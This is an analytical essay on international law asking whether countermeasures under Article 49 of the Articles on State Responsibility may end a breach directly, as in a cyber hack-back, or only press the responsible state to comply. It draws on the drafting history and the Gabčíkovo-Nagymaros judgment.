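# Whether countermeasures may stop harm directly or only press the responsible state to comply

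## Countermeasures and the disputed question

In international law, a countermeasure is a non-forcible act that would ordinarily be unlawful, but that a state may take against another state that has breached an obligation towards it. For instance, if a state's trading partner breaks a treaty, the state may stop performing its own obligations under that treaty or an unrelated obligation to the same partner. Lawyers once called such responses reprisals, a word that also covered armed force. The term "countermeasure" spread only in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

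States rely on countermeasures because there is no world police force. *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024), a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, describes enforcement as decentralised, with each state having to respond for itself when another violates its rights, apart from what the UN Security Council may decide. Few governments or lawyers now doubt that an injured state may take countermeasures, but they have not settled how a countermeasure may work. The injured state may certainly put pressure on the other state until that state stops the breach or makes good the damage. It is much less clear whether the injured state may stop the breach itself or take what it is owed.

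### What counts as a breach, and what follows from it

The usual starting point is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of 34 legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts widely treat them as a statement of customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires or permits it. In *'To deter and counteract economic coercion'*, Jackson and Paddeu (2025) note that the preamble to the European Union's Anti-Coercion Instrument treats the Articles' rules on countermeasures as customary. The Instrument, a regulation in force since 27 December 2023, provides for tariffs and other responses to economic pressure from outside the Union, including responses that breach the Union's obligations. However, Dias reports a continuing debate over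 how far the specific conditions in the Articles bind all states.

The analysis begins with what the Articles call an internationally wrongful act. The International Law Commission (2007), in the published report of its 2001 session, defines this as conduct that is attributable to a state and breaches one of that state's international obligations.

A state can act only through people, and attribution is the legal step that connects their conduct to it. International law treats the state as a single unit for this purpose, so a ministry or agency counts as part of the state even if domestic law gives it a separate legal personality. The conduct of private criminals is not automatically attributed to the state. Dias discusses the ransomware attacks of April to June 2022 on Costa Rica, in which two Russian-based groups crippled the customs, payroll and health systems and demanded $25 million.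 If those attacks were attributable to a state, that state probably breached the rule against intervening in another country's affairs. If the groups acted alone, a state with influence over them could still be responsible for its own failure to prevent the attacks.

That second possibility works because a state can breach an obligation by doing nothing. When militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice found Iran responsible partly for the "inaction" of authorities who should have stepped in. A breach also does not generally require bad intent or even damage. A state that promises by treaty to enact a uniform law and fails to do so has breached the treaty, even if no other party can show a loss.

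A state that commits a wrongful act becomes the responsible state, and Part Two of the Articles gives it new duties towards the injured state. It must stop the breach if it is still going on (cessation) and, if the circumstances call for them, offer assurances and guarantees that it will not repeat the breach. It must also make full reparation, which can take the form of restitution (putting things back as they were), compensation in money, or satisfaction, such as an acknowledgment of the breach or an expression of regret.

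A countermeasure is a way of getting the responsible state to perform those duties. The injured state breaches an obligation it owes the responsible state. In legal terms, the responsible state's earlier breach "precludes the wrongfulness" of the injured state's breach. The obligation survives, unlike when a treaty is terminated, so the injured state must resume performance once the reason for withholding it has gone.

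The excuse has two further limits. It works only against the responsible state, so a third country may still complain if the same act breaches an obligation owed to it. It also depends on the actual facts, not on what the injured state believed. In its commentary on the Articles, which *Countermeasures* reproduces together with later decisions, the Commission warns that a state which judges the situation for itself does so at its own risk. If there was no breach, the reply was unlawful.

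### Article 49 and its neighbours

The dispute centres on Article 49 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Its first paragraph provides that an injured state "may only take countermeasures" against the state responsible for the wrongful act "in order to induce that State to comply with its obligations under part ...", which are the duties of cessation and reparation just described. According to the Commission's commentary, "only" applies to the purpose of the measure as well as its target.

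Paragraph 2 limits countermeasures to not performing, "for the time being", obligations that the injured state owes the responsible state. Under paragraph 3, the injured state should, as far as possible, take countermeasures in a way that lets it resume performance later.

Other limits apply however one interprets "induce". A countermeasure must be proportionate, may not involve the threat or use of force, and may not infringe fundamental human rights or the inviolability of diplomats. The injured state must first demand that the responsible state comply, and must offer to negotiate. If several lawful measures would work, the injured state should choose one it can reverse.

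Countermeasures are also easily confused with retorsion, self-defence and necessity. Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaches no obligation, such as breaking off diplomatic relations or withdrawing voluntary aid, so it needs no excuse. Self-defence permits a state to use force, but only in reply to an armed attack. Necessity excuses an otherwise unlawful act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Because necessity requires no prior breach, a state that relies on it need not attribute the danger to anyone, as Lahmann (2020) points out in *Hacking Back and International Law*.

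### A server and an unpaid debt

On 13 March 2020 a cyber attack crippled Brno University Hospital, which then housed one of the largest Covid-19 testing facilities in the Czech Republic. Lahmann builds a hypothetical on this attack in which the defenders find the attackers' command server abroad and could shut it down. Suppose, similarly, that a government agency of State A uses a server in A to attack the computers of State B's hospitals. Assume that the hard factual questions are settled: the agency is an organ of A, B can prove it, and the attack breaches an obligation that A owes to B. A must therefore stop, and B may take countermeasures.

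B owes A an instalment on a loan. B has demanded that A call off the attack, and A has ignored the demand. B now refuses to pay the instalment and announces that it will pay on the day the attack ends.

This reply fits Article 49 easily. B is failing to perform an obligation it owes only to A. The failure is temporary, and B can reverse it with a bank transfer. Above all, the measure works by influencing A's decision. Losing the money gives A a reason to order its agency to stop, and giving that order would fulfil A's duty of cessation. The measure's weakness is that A may decide it can do without the money, and the attack on the hospitals continues in the meantime.

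B therefore considers a second reply. Its own cyber agency could break into the server in A and disable it, which would end the attack within minutes. This is known as hack-back. Assume that the intrusion would breach some obligation B owes A, probably the duty to respect A's sovereignty, but would cause no physical destruction or injury and fall well short of a use of force.

This case is hard to fit within the wording of Article 49. The attack stops without any decision by A, which may not even know what happened. On an ordinary reading, it is odd to say that B has induced A to comply with a duty when B has made A's compliance irrelevant. The idea of a temporary measure is awkward too. Under the commentary, B should end its countermeasure once A has been brought to comply. Yet if B restores the server and A's agency resumes the attack, then A never complied, and B only held off the harm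 while the server was down.

The difficulty is smaller if B disables the server and tells A that it will restore the server once A undertakes to leave the hospitals alone. Losing the server then puts pressure on A, much as losing the instalment did, and also protects the hospitals. The same technical act can therefore end the harm, press A to comply, or do both, depending on what B demands and what it offers to undo.

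The same problem arises with money. Suppose that A's agency stops after a month, and that the hospitals have lost 10 million euros. The breach is over, but B may still take countermeasures if A refuses to pay the compensation it owes. The Commission reasoned that otherwise a state could escape countermeasures just by ending its wrongful act, however serious the act was and however firmly the state refused to repair the damage. B may therefore withhold 10 million euros of loan repayments until A pays. But B might prefer to keep the money permanently, declare the hospitals compensated and treat both debts as settled. Both measures initially have the same financial effect on A. In the first case, however, B is still pressing A to make reparation, while in the second B has collected the reparation itself and does not intend to resume payment. The second is hard to reconcile with Article 49, which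 allows countermeasures only "for the time being".

The term "direct measure" can describe an act by which the injured state itself ends the harm or obtains the reparation, such as disabling the server or keeping the money as compensation.

### Two readings of "induce"

Under the inducement reading of Article 49, a countermeasure must work by pressing the responsible state to comply. Directly ending the harm or covering the loss is not enough. Under the direct-action reading, a countermeasure may itself bring about the cessation or reparation that the state owes.

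The text of Article 49 more plainly supports the first reading, that countermeasures may only press the responsible state to comply. To induce is to lead someone to do something, and under Article 49 the one induced is the responsible state. The Commission's commentary also supports this reading where it describes countermeasures as an instrument for achieving compliance with that state's obligations. Elsewhere, however, it describes injured states as acting to "procure" or to "ensure" cessation and reparation, and a state can procure a result by acting itself. The commentary's clearest statement of purpose, that countermeasures are "a form of inducement, not punishment", distinguishes them from retaliation. A state that switches off a server to protect its hospitals is not punishing anyone, so that statement alone does not decide whether its action falls outside the law of countermeasures.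 The drafting history is the place to look for how the drafters arrived at the word "induce" and what they meant it to exclude.

Dias argues that countermeasures may stop harm directly. She thinks "to induce" compliance can reasonably be read to include "to obtain" or "to secure" it. She adds that countermeasures are coercive by nature, that coercing a state by direct action differs little from coercing it indirectly, and that sometimes only direct action will work. She also doubts that anyone can reliably distinguish the two. For example, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a state that freezes foreign assets wants to put pressure on their owner or keep the assets from being used in the wrongful act.

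The point about the line is a good one, as B's offer to restore the server on conditions shows. The point about coercion is weaker. A state that loses its server without warning or demand has not been coerced into anything, because the injured state has acted without needing its cooperation. Dias's conclusion is more cautious than some of her arguments. She writes that countermeasures may "arguably" take the form of direct action, provided that they seek to induce compliance. Inducement then remains the required aim, and direct action is one permitted means to it. This would cover B's conditional shutdown of the server. It would less clearly cover a shutdown that B carries out only to save the hospitals, asking nothing of A.

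Much legal writing does not address the problem. Lahmann defines a countermeasure by its aim of inducing the other state to comply, then concludes in the next sentence that Germany could hack back to "thwart or terminate" a foreign state's attack on a German hospital. He does not explain how terminating the attack would induce that state to do anything. *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by European and Chinese scholars, briefly defines a countermeasure as a state's non-performance of an obligation in response to another state's wrongful act. This definition does not mention purpose, and disabling the server easily meets it. The difficulty arises only when one adds Article 49's requirement that the measure serve to induce compliance.

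If disabling the server can be a countermeasure, State B can justify it without showing an armed attack or a grave and imminent peril, although B must still prove that A was responsible and keep within the other limits. If it cannot, B needs another legal argument. B could claim that the intrusion breached no obligation, since, as Lahmann notes, lawyers have not settled whether sovereignty is itself a rule that a state can violate. It could claim self-defence only if the attack on the hospitals was grave enough to count as an armed attack, and most cyber operations are not. It could also plead necessity, but the conditions are strict and states have often failed to meet them in court. If all these arguments fail, B has itself committed an internationally wrongful act. A is then an injured state with respect to the server, even though it started the dispute, and B owes it cessation and reparation.

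## How Article 49 came to say "induce"

States took direct measures long before anyone spoke of inducement. Under the older law, an injured state could answer a breach with reprisals, a word said to come from the French *reprendre*, to take back. Miron (2022) explains in *Countermeasures and Sanctions*, a published course of lectures, that the victim of a wrong originally seized property up to the value of its loss. It could take the property from any member of the wrongdoer's community, because the whole community was liable. The seizure made good the loss whether or not the wrongdoer agreed to pay.

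Armed reprisals had a harsher purpose. The jurist Georges Abi-Saab, whom Miron quotes, calls it largely punitive because an injured state that received no reparation restored the balance by inflicting equivalent damage. The older law therefore mixed pressure on the wrongdoer with self-payment and revenge. States first limited the means of reprisal: a 1907 convention prohibited using force to recover debts, and international law has generally prohibited armed reprisals since the UN Charter of 1945. These limits did not settle what purposes a peaceful reprisal could serve.

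### Two arbitrations

The Naulilaa award of 1928 is the classic statement of the old rule. In 1914 Portuguese soldiers in Angola killed a German official and two officers, and German colonial troops attacked Portuguese posts in reply. Portugal claimed compensation, and the arbitrators held the German attacks unlawful. Miron notes that their ruling set out the requirements of a prior wrong, proportionality and a prior demand for redress.

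The arbitrators also said that a reprisal temporarily suspends a rule of law between the two states and seeks to impose on the offender either reparation or a return to legality, so as to avoid new offences. "Impose" is a stronger verb than "induce", and it leaves the method open. A state that seizes goods worth its loss, for example, has arguably imposed reparation. But the case concerned raids on colonial forts, which neither ended a continuing breach nor recovered anything, so the tribunal did not need to consider whether a state could lawfully do either for itself.

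The Air Services award of 1978 concerned France's refusal to let Pan American change to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris. The United States had responded by preparing to stop Air France from flying to Los Angeles, and the tribunal upheld that response. In a passage that Dias quotes, it held that a state may, within the limits on armed force, "affirm its rights through 'counter-measures'". The tribunal said these measures should aim to restore equality between the parties and encourage them to continue negotiating towards an acceptable solution.

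That describes pressure, which fits the facts. Keeping Air France out of Los Angeles would not have brought Pan American's passengers to Paris, so the United States needed France to change its position. The award therefore supports the inducement reading as an account of how countermeasures normally work, but not as a limit on how they may work, since nobody had tried another way. The phrase "affirm its rights" is certainly broad enough to cover a state that acts directly.

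The French scholar Denis Alland, whom Miron quotes, writes that the International Law Commission replaced "sanction" with "countermeasure" in its drafts on state responsibility shortly after the award. Miron observes that "sanction" suggests a legal power to punish. The new word did not suggest such a power, but neither did it make clear what the measures were for.

### The drafts of 1991 to 1996

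For each topic, the International Law Commission appoints one of its members as special rapporteur to write reports and propose text. In the early 1990s the rapporteur on state responsibility was Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz. His *Third Report on State Responsibility* (Arangio-Ruiz, 1991) still gave reprisals and countermeasures separate headings. But in May 1992 he told the Commission that he had decided "to conform to fashion" and speak of countermeasures, and that members should treat the two words as synonyms.

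The remark supports the direct-action reading. If countermeasures are reprisals without armed force, one would expect them to include the older direct forms that need no force, such as seizing property. The Commission's final commentary also supports this reading. There the Commission says that the new term covers the part of reprisals "not associated with armed conflict". That passage removes force from what states inherited from the older law, but does not mention direct measures.

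In the same month Arangio-Ruiz began submitting his next report, *Quatrième rapport sur la responsabilité des États* (1992), whose first chapter deals with conditions and functions. Dias cites it, along with the Commission's own report for that year, as evidence that most members and governments thought countermeasures served only to restore compliance. She finds the competing view, that they also punished, in a Commission document of 1970 and in a French comment as late as 1998. She also cites the 1992 report on how difficult it is in practice to tell retaliation from restoration.

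The debate over purpose was thus mainly between compliance and punishment. But the drafters knew about direct measures. Dias bases her account of the old reprisals, including their direct and forcible character, on both of Arangio-Ruiz's reports. She also cites paragraphs from each report, without quoting them, to support her conclusion that countermeasures may still be direct. The drafters could, however, record that states used to help themselves without deciding that they still may.

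Some members of the International Law Commission doubted whether it should deal with countermeasures at all. In the *Summary records of the meetings of the forty-fourth session*, Mr Shi is recorded as having suggested leaving them aside, at least for a time. The chairman disagreed, saying they were one of the remedies available to an injured state. Later in the decade, according to Dias, several developing countries objected that countermeasures were archaic and favoured powerful states over small and weak ones. Defining a permitted purpose for countermeasures was one way to address these worries about abuse.

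Crawford, a Cambridge professor and Commission member who later became its special rapporteur, thought the main question was the policy question of how to develop a satisfactory regime (Crawford 1994). He considered it secondary whether the result recorded existing law or developed it. This weakens the argument from continuity with reprisals, because if the members saw themselves as designing a regime, they may have meant to abandon some of the old practice.

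The Commission adopted a complete first draft in 1996, which already used the disputed verb "induce". Article 47 defined countermeasures as an injured state's failure to comply with its own obligations towards the wrongdoer "in order to induce it to comply" with the duties that follow from a breach. A year later the International Court of Justice relied on the draft articles when it listed the conditions for a countermeasure, including the purpose of inducing compliance.

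Dias finds "obtaining" or "securing" compliance in the commentary to the same draft. If she is right, the drafters used "induce" in the article and looser verbs when they explained it. She adds that the Commission's documents treated direct and indirect countermeasures as equivalent in nature. That would support her view, but both kinds would still have to aim at inducing compliance, the condition Dias herself attaches to direct action.

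She also draws support from a distinction that the Commission abandoned. The 1996 scheme separated ordinary countermeasures from "interim measures of protection", which an injured state could take urgently without prior notice or an offer to negotiate. Dias reports that some governments wanted this distinction dropped because the measures were of the same kind. But the distinction concerned timing, and a state can freeze a bank account urgently only to apply pressure. The decision to drop the category is therefore weak evidence on whether a state may end a breach itself.

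### What governments asked Crawford to change

As special rapporteur, Crawford returned to the subject in *Third report on State responsibility* (2000). Dias cites this report to support the points that countermeasures are inherently coercive and must not be permanent, and again when she warns that irreversible measures can easily amount to punishment. The revised text turned the 1996 definition into a restriction, under which an injured state "may only" take countermeasures to induce compliance.

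Governments then sent in comments, which Crawford (2001) tabulated beside his replies in *Fourth report on State responsibility*. Several governments wanted to change how Article 50, which later became Article 49, described the purpose of countermeasures.

Japan proposed to define the object of countermeasures as "inducing compliance with the primary obligation", meaning the rule that the responsible state had originally broken. This would have sharply narrowed the law, because a state could not have taken countermeasures just to secure reparation. In the hospital example, State B could have withheld its loan repayments while the attack continued, but not to obtain compensation afterwards. Crawford replied that countermeasures might also be justified when the responsible state failed in its other duties under Part Two, provided that the general conditions were met.

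Greece wanted to replace "its obligations under Part Two" with "its obligations under international law". Crawford thought the existing phrase was more precise. Mexico asked for more emphasis on the exceptional character of countermeasures, but it opposed regulating them at all because it thought regulation would tend to legitimise them.

Japan and the United States also wanted the proportionality rule to refer to what was needed to make the responsible state comply. The American draft would have taken into account "the degree of response necessary to induce" that state to meet its obligations. Crawford answered that the provision on the purpose of countermeasures already implied this. A measure much stronger than necessary would therefore be hard to defend as inducement, though one too weak to influence the other government might be lawful but pointless.

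All of these comments concern what the responsible state must be made to do or how hard the injured state may push. Nobody in Crawford's table proposed a different verb from "induce" or asked whether an injured state could end the breach itself. Governments were probably not thinking about direct measures, rather than assuming that they were plainly excluded or plainly allowed. In its commentary, the Commission gives frozen assets, suspended transit rights and suspended trade agreements as examples of countermeasures, all of which leave the responsible state to decide whether to comply. Dias notes that the debate over direct action has grown because new technologies let a state stop a breach without physical action on the other state's territory.

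Dias does, however, point to governments that used broader language than "induce", referring to obtaining or securing compliance. She cites Chile, Tunisia, Italy, Thailand, the United States and Belarus in 1992, Argentina and Bulgaria in 1996, and Jordan and Russia in 2001, all from debates in the Sixth Committee, the UN General Assembly's legal committee.

The list shows that governments from several regions did not treat "induce" as a term of art, but it doesn't show that any of them had direct measures in mind. The United States, for example, appears on Dias's list for 1992, yet its comments on the later draft proposed a text built around the word "induce". The simpler explanation is that its lawyers were using two ordinary expressions for the same idea, though it may have changed its mind about how countermeasures work.

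### The commentary of 2001

The draft commentary that the International Law Commission (2001) had before it by 18 July of that year includes the sentence about "inducement, not punishment" in its explanation of the words "for the time being". In the preceding sentence, the Commission describes the aim of countermeasures as restoring a condition of legality between the injured state and the responsible state, not creating new situations that cannot be rectified "whatever the response of the latter State". The passage is therefore directed at permanent measures as well as punitive ones. It counts against a state keeping the other's money for good, but has less bearing on a state disabling a server that it can switch back on.

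Another passage in the July draft bears more directly on how a countermeasure works. The drafters explained that a state should not answer human rights violations with violations of its own because such a response would probably have no "instrumental effect" in bringing the responsible state to comply. They judged a measure by its likely influence on the other government, as the inducement reading would. The published commentary instead gives the reason that human rights obligations are not reciprocal and that states owe them to individuals as well as to other states.

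That change came from a proposal by the French member Alain Pellet, recorded in the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2706th meeting* (2001). Pellet's objection concerned the nature of human rights, so the change does not show that the Commission had second thoughts about inducement. But the final text omits the clearest reasoning about how countermeasures work.

On 8 August the members adopted, without recorded debate, the commentary's first three paragraphs on Article 49, which set out the purpose. That afternoon they did the same with the paragraph on inducement and punishment. The debate was about satisfaction, the largely symbolic form of reparation. Crawford explained that the drafting committee had considered whether a state could use countermeasures "to insist on satisfaction" after the breach had ended and the other side had paid or offered compensation. Giorgio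 Gaja suggested adding that countermeasures were unlikely to be appropriate "to obtain" assurances of non-repetition. No member is recorded as remarking on the difference between insisting on something and obtaining it.

An editing error at the same meeting is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the commentary's verbs. The July draft opened by describing measures that an injured state may take "in order to procure cessation and reparation", and "procure" is one of the verbs that give the direct-action reading some support. Pellet proposed a clearer French sentence, about measures that would be unlawful *if* the injured state had not taken them in response to a breach. The English version split this sentence in two and lost the "if". In the commentary as reproduced in *Countermeasures*, the measures "were not taken" in order to procure cessation and reparation, which is the reverse of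 what the Commission meant. The slip is easy to correct, but it is hard to believe that the Commission chose "procure" in that sentence to settle a dispute about direct measures.

### Reading "induce" both ways

The inducement reading rests on more than the verb "induce". Article 49 also requires the purpose to be the responsible state's own compliance, and "only" rules out any other. If State B disables a server in State A solely to save its own hospitals, its purpose is legitimate and even admirable, but it is not acting to make State A comply, as Article 49 requires.

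Even if "induce" can include "obtain", as Dias holds, and the article allows measures "in order to obtain that State's compliance", State A must still be the one that complies. A creditor who takes money from a debtor's wallet has obtained the money but not the debtor's payment. Similarly, State B can stop the attack without obtaining A's compliance with its duty to stop. Reading "induce" as "obtain" therefore does little to support measures that stop harm directly, because the article still refers to "compliance".

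The direct-action reading is stronger if the noun changes too, and the question becomes whether B has procured *cessation*. The commentary uses this wording, and B's hospitals need the attack to end, whoever ends it. But cessation is a duty of the responsible state, and cutting off A's server interrupts A without making it perform that duty. Dias herself describes direct action as the injured state carrying out these duties "in substitution for the responsible state". That would be a significant remedy in its own right, and drafters who intended to create it would probably have said so.

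Legal writers often move between these expressions without seeing a problem. Miron describes countermeasures as tools to induce the wrongdoer to stop, then says that their object is also "to obtain compensation". A few lines later she writes that states adopt them "to secure compliance". She also quotes Crawford's later definition, from 2013, which refers to inducing the other state to perform its duties of cessation and reparation. These passages confirm that "obtain" and "secure" are natural words to use about countermeasures, so a writer's use of them is weak evidence that the writer has accepted direct measures.

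A better argument for direct action relies on the purpose of Article 49. The drafters mainly wanted to exclude punishment, but also measures against third states and measures that could not later be undone. Temporarily shutting down the server behind an attack need not be any of these. On this argument, lawyers should not treat a measure that ends a breach remotely and without force as prohibited just because the drafters did not foresee it.

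This is persuasive as an account of the drafting history. The record from 1991 to 2001 does not show the Commission deciding at any stage whether an injured state may end the breach itself, so it is wrong to say that it considered and rejected direct measures. But the wording still counts against such measures, even though the drafters did not have the question in mind. They kept "induce" from 1996 onwards while governments argued over the words around it, and they strengthened it with "only". Anyone defending a purely protective shutdown as a countermeasure must therefore rely on the reasons behind Article 49 against its more natural meaning.

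That is not a serious obstacle, because the Articles are not a treaty. Their wording is evidence of customary law, and other evidence can outweigh it. States could accept direct measures as lawful even though the Commission never provided for them, and courts could recognise that they had.

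## Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube

The International Court of Justice came close to ruling on a direct measure in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary had abandoned a hydroelectric scheme that it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia. Czechoslovakia, the injured state, responded by damming the Danube on its own territory and running the scheme alone.

### A power station without water

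Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed their treaty on 16 September 1977. They planned to dam the Danube at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, and send water through a bypass canal in Czechoslovakia to a 720-megawatt power station at Gabčíkovo. A second dam and a smaller power station at Nagymaros, in Hungary, would even out changes in water level downstream. Each state would pay half the cost and receive half the electricity, and they would jointly own the main works. The treaty described the scheme as a "single and indivisible operational system of works".

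After intense criticism at home, the Hungarian government suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and at Dunakiliti in July, then abandoned Nagymaros in October. It pleaded ecological necessity, arguing that the scheme threatened Budapest's drinking water and the plants and wildlife of the Szigetköz, a Hungarian plain beside the river. The International Court of Justice rejected this plea because Hungary had not shown that the dangers were sufficiently certain or imminent, and could have dealt with them in other ways. The Court therefore found that Hungary had breached the treaty.

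The suspension at Dunakiliti left Czechoslovakia with a nearly finished power station and a completed canal, but the dam meant to feed them was in Hungary. In September 1990 Hungary learned of seven possible solutions drawn up by a Bratislava engineering firm. Six required Hungary's agreement. Under the seventh, Variant C, Czechoslovakia would dam the Danube about ten kilometres upstream at Čunovo, where it owned both banks.

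Work on Variant C began in November 1991. The following May Hungary announced that it was terminating the treaty, although the Court later held that this had no legal effect. In October 1992 Czechoslovakia built a pontoon bridge out of river barges, dropped large stones into the riverbed and reinforced them with concrete. This diverted between 80 and 90 per cent of the Danube's water into the canal. Slovakia, which became independent on 1 January 1993, took over the dam and Czechoslovakia's side of the dispute.

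### Self-help or pressure

Variant C looks like a direct measure because it gave Czechoslovakia much of what the treaty had promised without requiring Hungary to perform. Hungary had failed to close the river at Dunakiliti, so Czechoslovakia closed it at Čunovo. The substitute was imperfect because its reservoir held about 30 per cent less water and Gabčíkovo ran on the river's ordinary flow instead of concentrating production at times of peak demand. But Czechoslovakia also took more than Hungary owed it, because it kept all the benefits when the treaty entitled it to half.

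The dam may also have pressed Hungary to return to the treaty. While Hungary stayed out, it lost water and received no electricity in exchange. It had abandoned its works on environmental grounds, but by its own account Variant C was practically as dangerous as the original scheme. Staying out therefore no longer protected the Szigetköz, and returning would have given Hungary half the electricity and a say in how much water stayed in the old riverbed.

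Some of Czechoslovakia's conduct fits this explanation. It warned Hungary in October 1989 that it would start a provisional project if the breach continued, and it repeatedly asked Hungary to resume work. In August 1991 it offered to carry out any agreed solution, based on the treaty, that would put Gabčíkovo into operation. In April 1992 its prime minister wrote that there was still time to agree before the damming in October.

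Other evidence suggests that Czechoslovakia mainly wanted to get the power station running. In its 1989 warning, it described the purpose of the provisional project as preventing further losses. In January 1992 it offered to stop work if experts and a test run confirmed that the ecological harm outweighed the benefits, a condition unrelated to whether Hungary resumed performance. Its refusal to pause construction during negotiations is consistent with either aim, since a state that wants to keep up pressure also has no reason to pause.

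### "Approximate application"

Before the Court, Slovakia mainly argued that Czechoslovakia had not breached the treaty. It described Variant C as an "approximate application" of the treaty, an idea it took from a 1956 opinion by Judge Hersch Lauterpacht. Lauterpacht had written that if one party's conduct makes it impossible to apply a legal instrument literally, the instrument should be applied in the way that comes closest to its primary object. On this view, Czechoslovakia was performing the treaty as well as it could without Hungary.

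This argument resembles the case for direct measures, but it is made in terms of treaty law, under which the injured state may bring about for itself the result that the other state promised. The International Court of Justice did not decide whether such a principle exists, but held that, if it did, it could apply only within the limits of the treaty. The Court also held that one state could not carry out alone a project that the treaty defined as jointly owned and operated. Variant C looked somewhat like the original project, but the Court found that it "differed sharply from it in its legal characteristics".

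Slovakia also pointed out that Hungary had already agreed to the diversion of the river. The Court replied that Hungary had done so only as part of a joint operation with shared benefits. Hungary broke the treaty by pulling out, but it did not forfeit its basic right to an equitable and reasonable share of the Danube.

The Court's reasoning supports the distinction between obtaining a result and obtaining the other state's compliance. Czechoslovakia got water to its turbines, but that did not amount to performance of the treaty. However, the reasoning depends heavily on the treaty's requirement that the two states operate the dam jointly, which one state cannot do alone. A cyber attack on a hospital, by contrast, can end in the same way whoever ends it.

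Slovakia also argued that Czechoslovakia had a duty to limit its losses, and thereby the compensation Hungary would owe. The Court accepted that such a duty might affect the calculation of damages, but said that it could not justify an otherwise wrongful act. A state that stops a harm itself can nearly always say that it was limiting its losses, but after this judgment it also needs a recognised excuse, such as countermeasures or necessity.

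### Paragraphs 82 to 87

The Court next considered whether countermeasures could excuse the breach. In paragraph 82 it noted that Slovakia had not relied primarily on this defence, and had said only that Variant C "could be presented as a justified countermeasure". Judge Vereshchetin explained in his dissent why Slovakia was reluctant. A state that pleads countermeasures accepts that its act would otherwise be unlawful, and Slovakia denied that. He added that Slovakia "did not fully develop" the defence, so the judges probably heard little argument about what Variant C was for.

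Under the first condition, in paragraph 83, a countermeasure must respond to another state's earlier wrongful act and be directed against that state. Variant C met both requirements. Under paragraph 84, the injured state must first have called on the other state to stop its wrongful conduct or make reparation. Czechoslovakia had repeatedly done this.

In paragraph 85 the Court rejected the defence because the diversion was not proportionate. It held that a countermeasure's effects must match the injury that prompted it, taking account of the rights at stake. The Court cited a 1929 judgment on the River Oder, in which its predecessor had held that all states along a navigable river have equal rights to use it, and said that modern law had strengthened this principle for uses other than navigation. It found that Czechoslovakia had taken sole control of a shared resource and deprived Hungary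 of its equitable and reasonable share, with continuing effects on the ecology of the Szigetköz.

Hungary had earlier consented to a plan that could have left as little as 50 cubic metres of water per second in the old riverbed, besides the supply to the side channels, so it had clearly been willing to accept a very large diversion. The Court found in paragraph 86 that this consent did not authorise Czechoslovakia to divert so much water unilaterally.

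The Court looked mainly at the kind of right Hungary had lost and did not weigh Czechoslovakia's financial losses against the value of the water. The United Nations commentary on proportionality cites this part of the judgment and likewise requires states to consider "qualitative" factors as well as the size of the injury. The finding is therefore less of an obstacle to direct measures in general than it may first appear. Disabling a server that an agency uses only for attacks does not appropriate a shared resource, and the agency has no comparable right to keep attacking from it.

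In paragraph 87, the Court concluded that the diversion was not a lawful countermeasure because it was disproportionate. It was therefore "not required to pass upon one other condition", namely that the purpose of a countermeasure "must be to induce the wrongdoing State to comply" with its international obligations, and that the measure "must therefore be reversible". The Court stated this condition but did not decide whether Czechoslovakia had meant to induce Hungary to comply, or whether Variant C was reversible.

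Because the defence failed, Slovakia owed Hungary compensation for the diversion, even though Hungary's breach had come first. Hungary also owed Slovakia compensation for abandoning its works. The Court suggested that the two states could settle the matter by cancelling their claims.

### Why a countermeasure must be reversible

The word "therefore" in paragraph 87 makes reversibility a consequence of a countermeasure's purpose. The Court did not explain why, but a likely reason is that pressure works only if compliance will end it. If returning to the treaty would not restore Hungary's share of the river, losing that share gave Hungary no reason to return.

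However, reversibility alone does not show that a measure was meant to induce compliance, because a state can take a measure that is easy to undo without intending to influence anyone.

It is also unclear what must be reversible. Judge Vereshchetin's dissent at the International Court of Justice records Slovakia's view that Variant C was temporary and reversible. Some of the water could be returned to the old riverbed, and in 1995 the two states agreed on an annual average of 400 cubic metres per second for it. But nobody could restore the flow already lost, and the dam was permanent. The Court thought that ordering its demolition would be "out of touch with reality" when the existing works could serve the treaty's objectives.

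The legal relationship was easier to restore. The Court held that the treaty remained in force and that, unless the parties agreed otherwise, they should operate the Čunovo dam jointly and share its benefits equally. Variant C may have been reversible if that means only that the injured state can resume performing its own obligations, which Article 49 requires as far as possible, but probably was not if the injured state must be able to undo the measure's effects.

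Slovakia's requests to the Court make it harder to claim that the measure was temporary. Slovakia argued that keeping the river closed at Čunovo was a guarantee against further breaches by Hungary, although an equivalent guarantee from Hungary could replace it. This argument could equally be a way of pressing Hungary for a promise or a reason to keep the dam for as long as Slovakia distrusted Hungary.

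### Support for the two readings

Paragraph 87 supports the inducement reading. The Court said that the purpose of a countermeasure "must" be to induce compliance, and did not mention ending the breach directly as an alternative. But its decision did not depend on this statement, which is therefore *obiter dictum* and carries less weight than a ruling. The statement is also weak as independent evidence of customary law, because the Court was drawing on the Commission's 1996 draft and gave no examples of states accepting the purpose condition.

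The judgment gives less support to the direct-action reading. The Court did not reject Variant C at the outset on the ground that one state may not carry out another's part, and it found that the measure met the first two conditions. This is only weak evidence that a direct measure can be a countermeasure, because courts often reject a defence on one ground and leave the others undecided.

Five of the fifteen judges at the International Court of Justice voted that Czechoslovakia could lawfully put Variant C into operation. Judge Vereshchetin, dissenting, thought it a valid countermeasure so far as Hungary persisted in its breach. Judge Parra-Aranguren, also dissenting, came closer to endorsing direct performance, writing that Czechoslovakia "took over Hungary's role" to achieve the treaty's object and purpose. However, he relied on the treaty still being in force, which is closer to the argument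 from approximate application than to the law of countermeasures.

By nine votes to six, the Court held that Czechoslovakia had acted lawfully while building Variant C, because it could still have abandoned the works if the two states had reached an agreement. It acted unlawfully only when it diverted the river. Czechoslovakia was most clearly applying pressure during construction, when Hungary could see the dam going up and could still negotiate to prevent its use. Because construction was lawful, Czechoslovakia did not need to justify that pressure. It needed a justification only for the diversion, by which it also began to take the benefits of the project.

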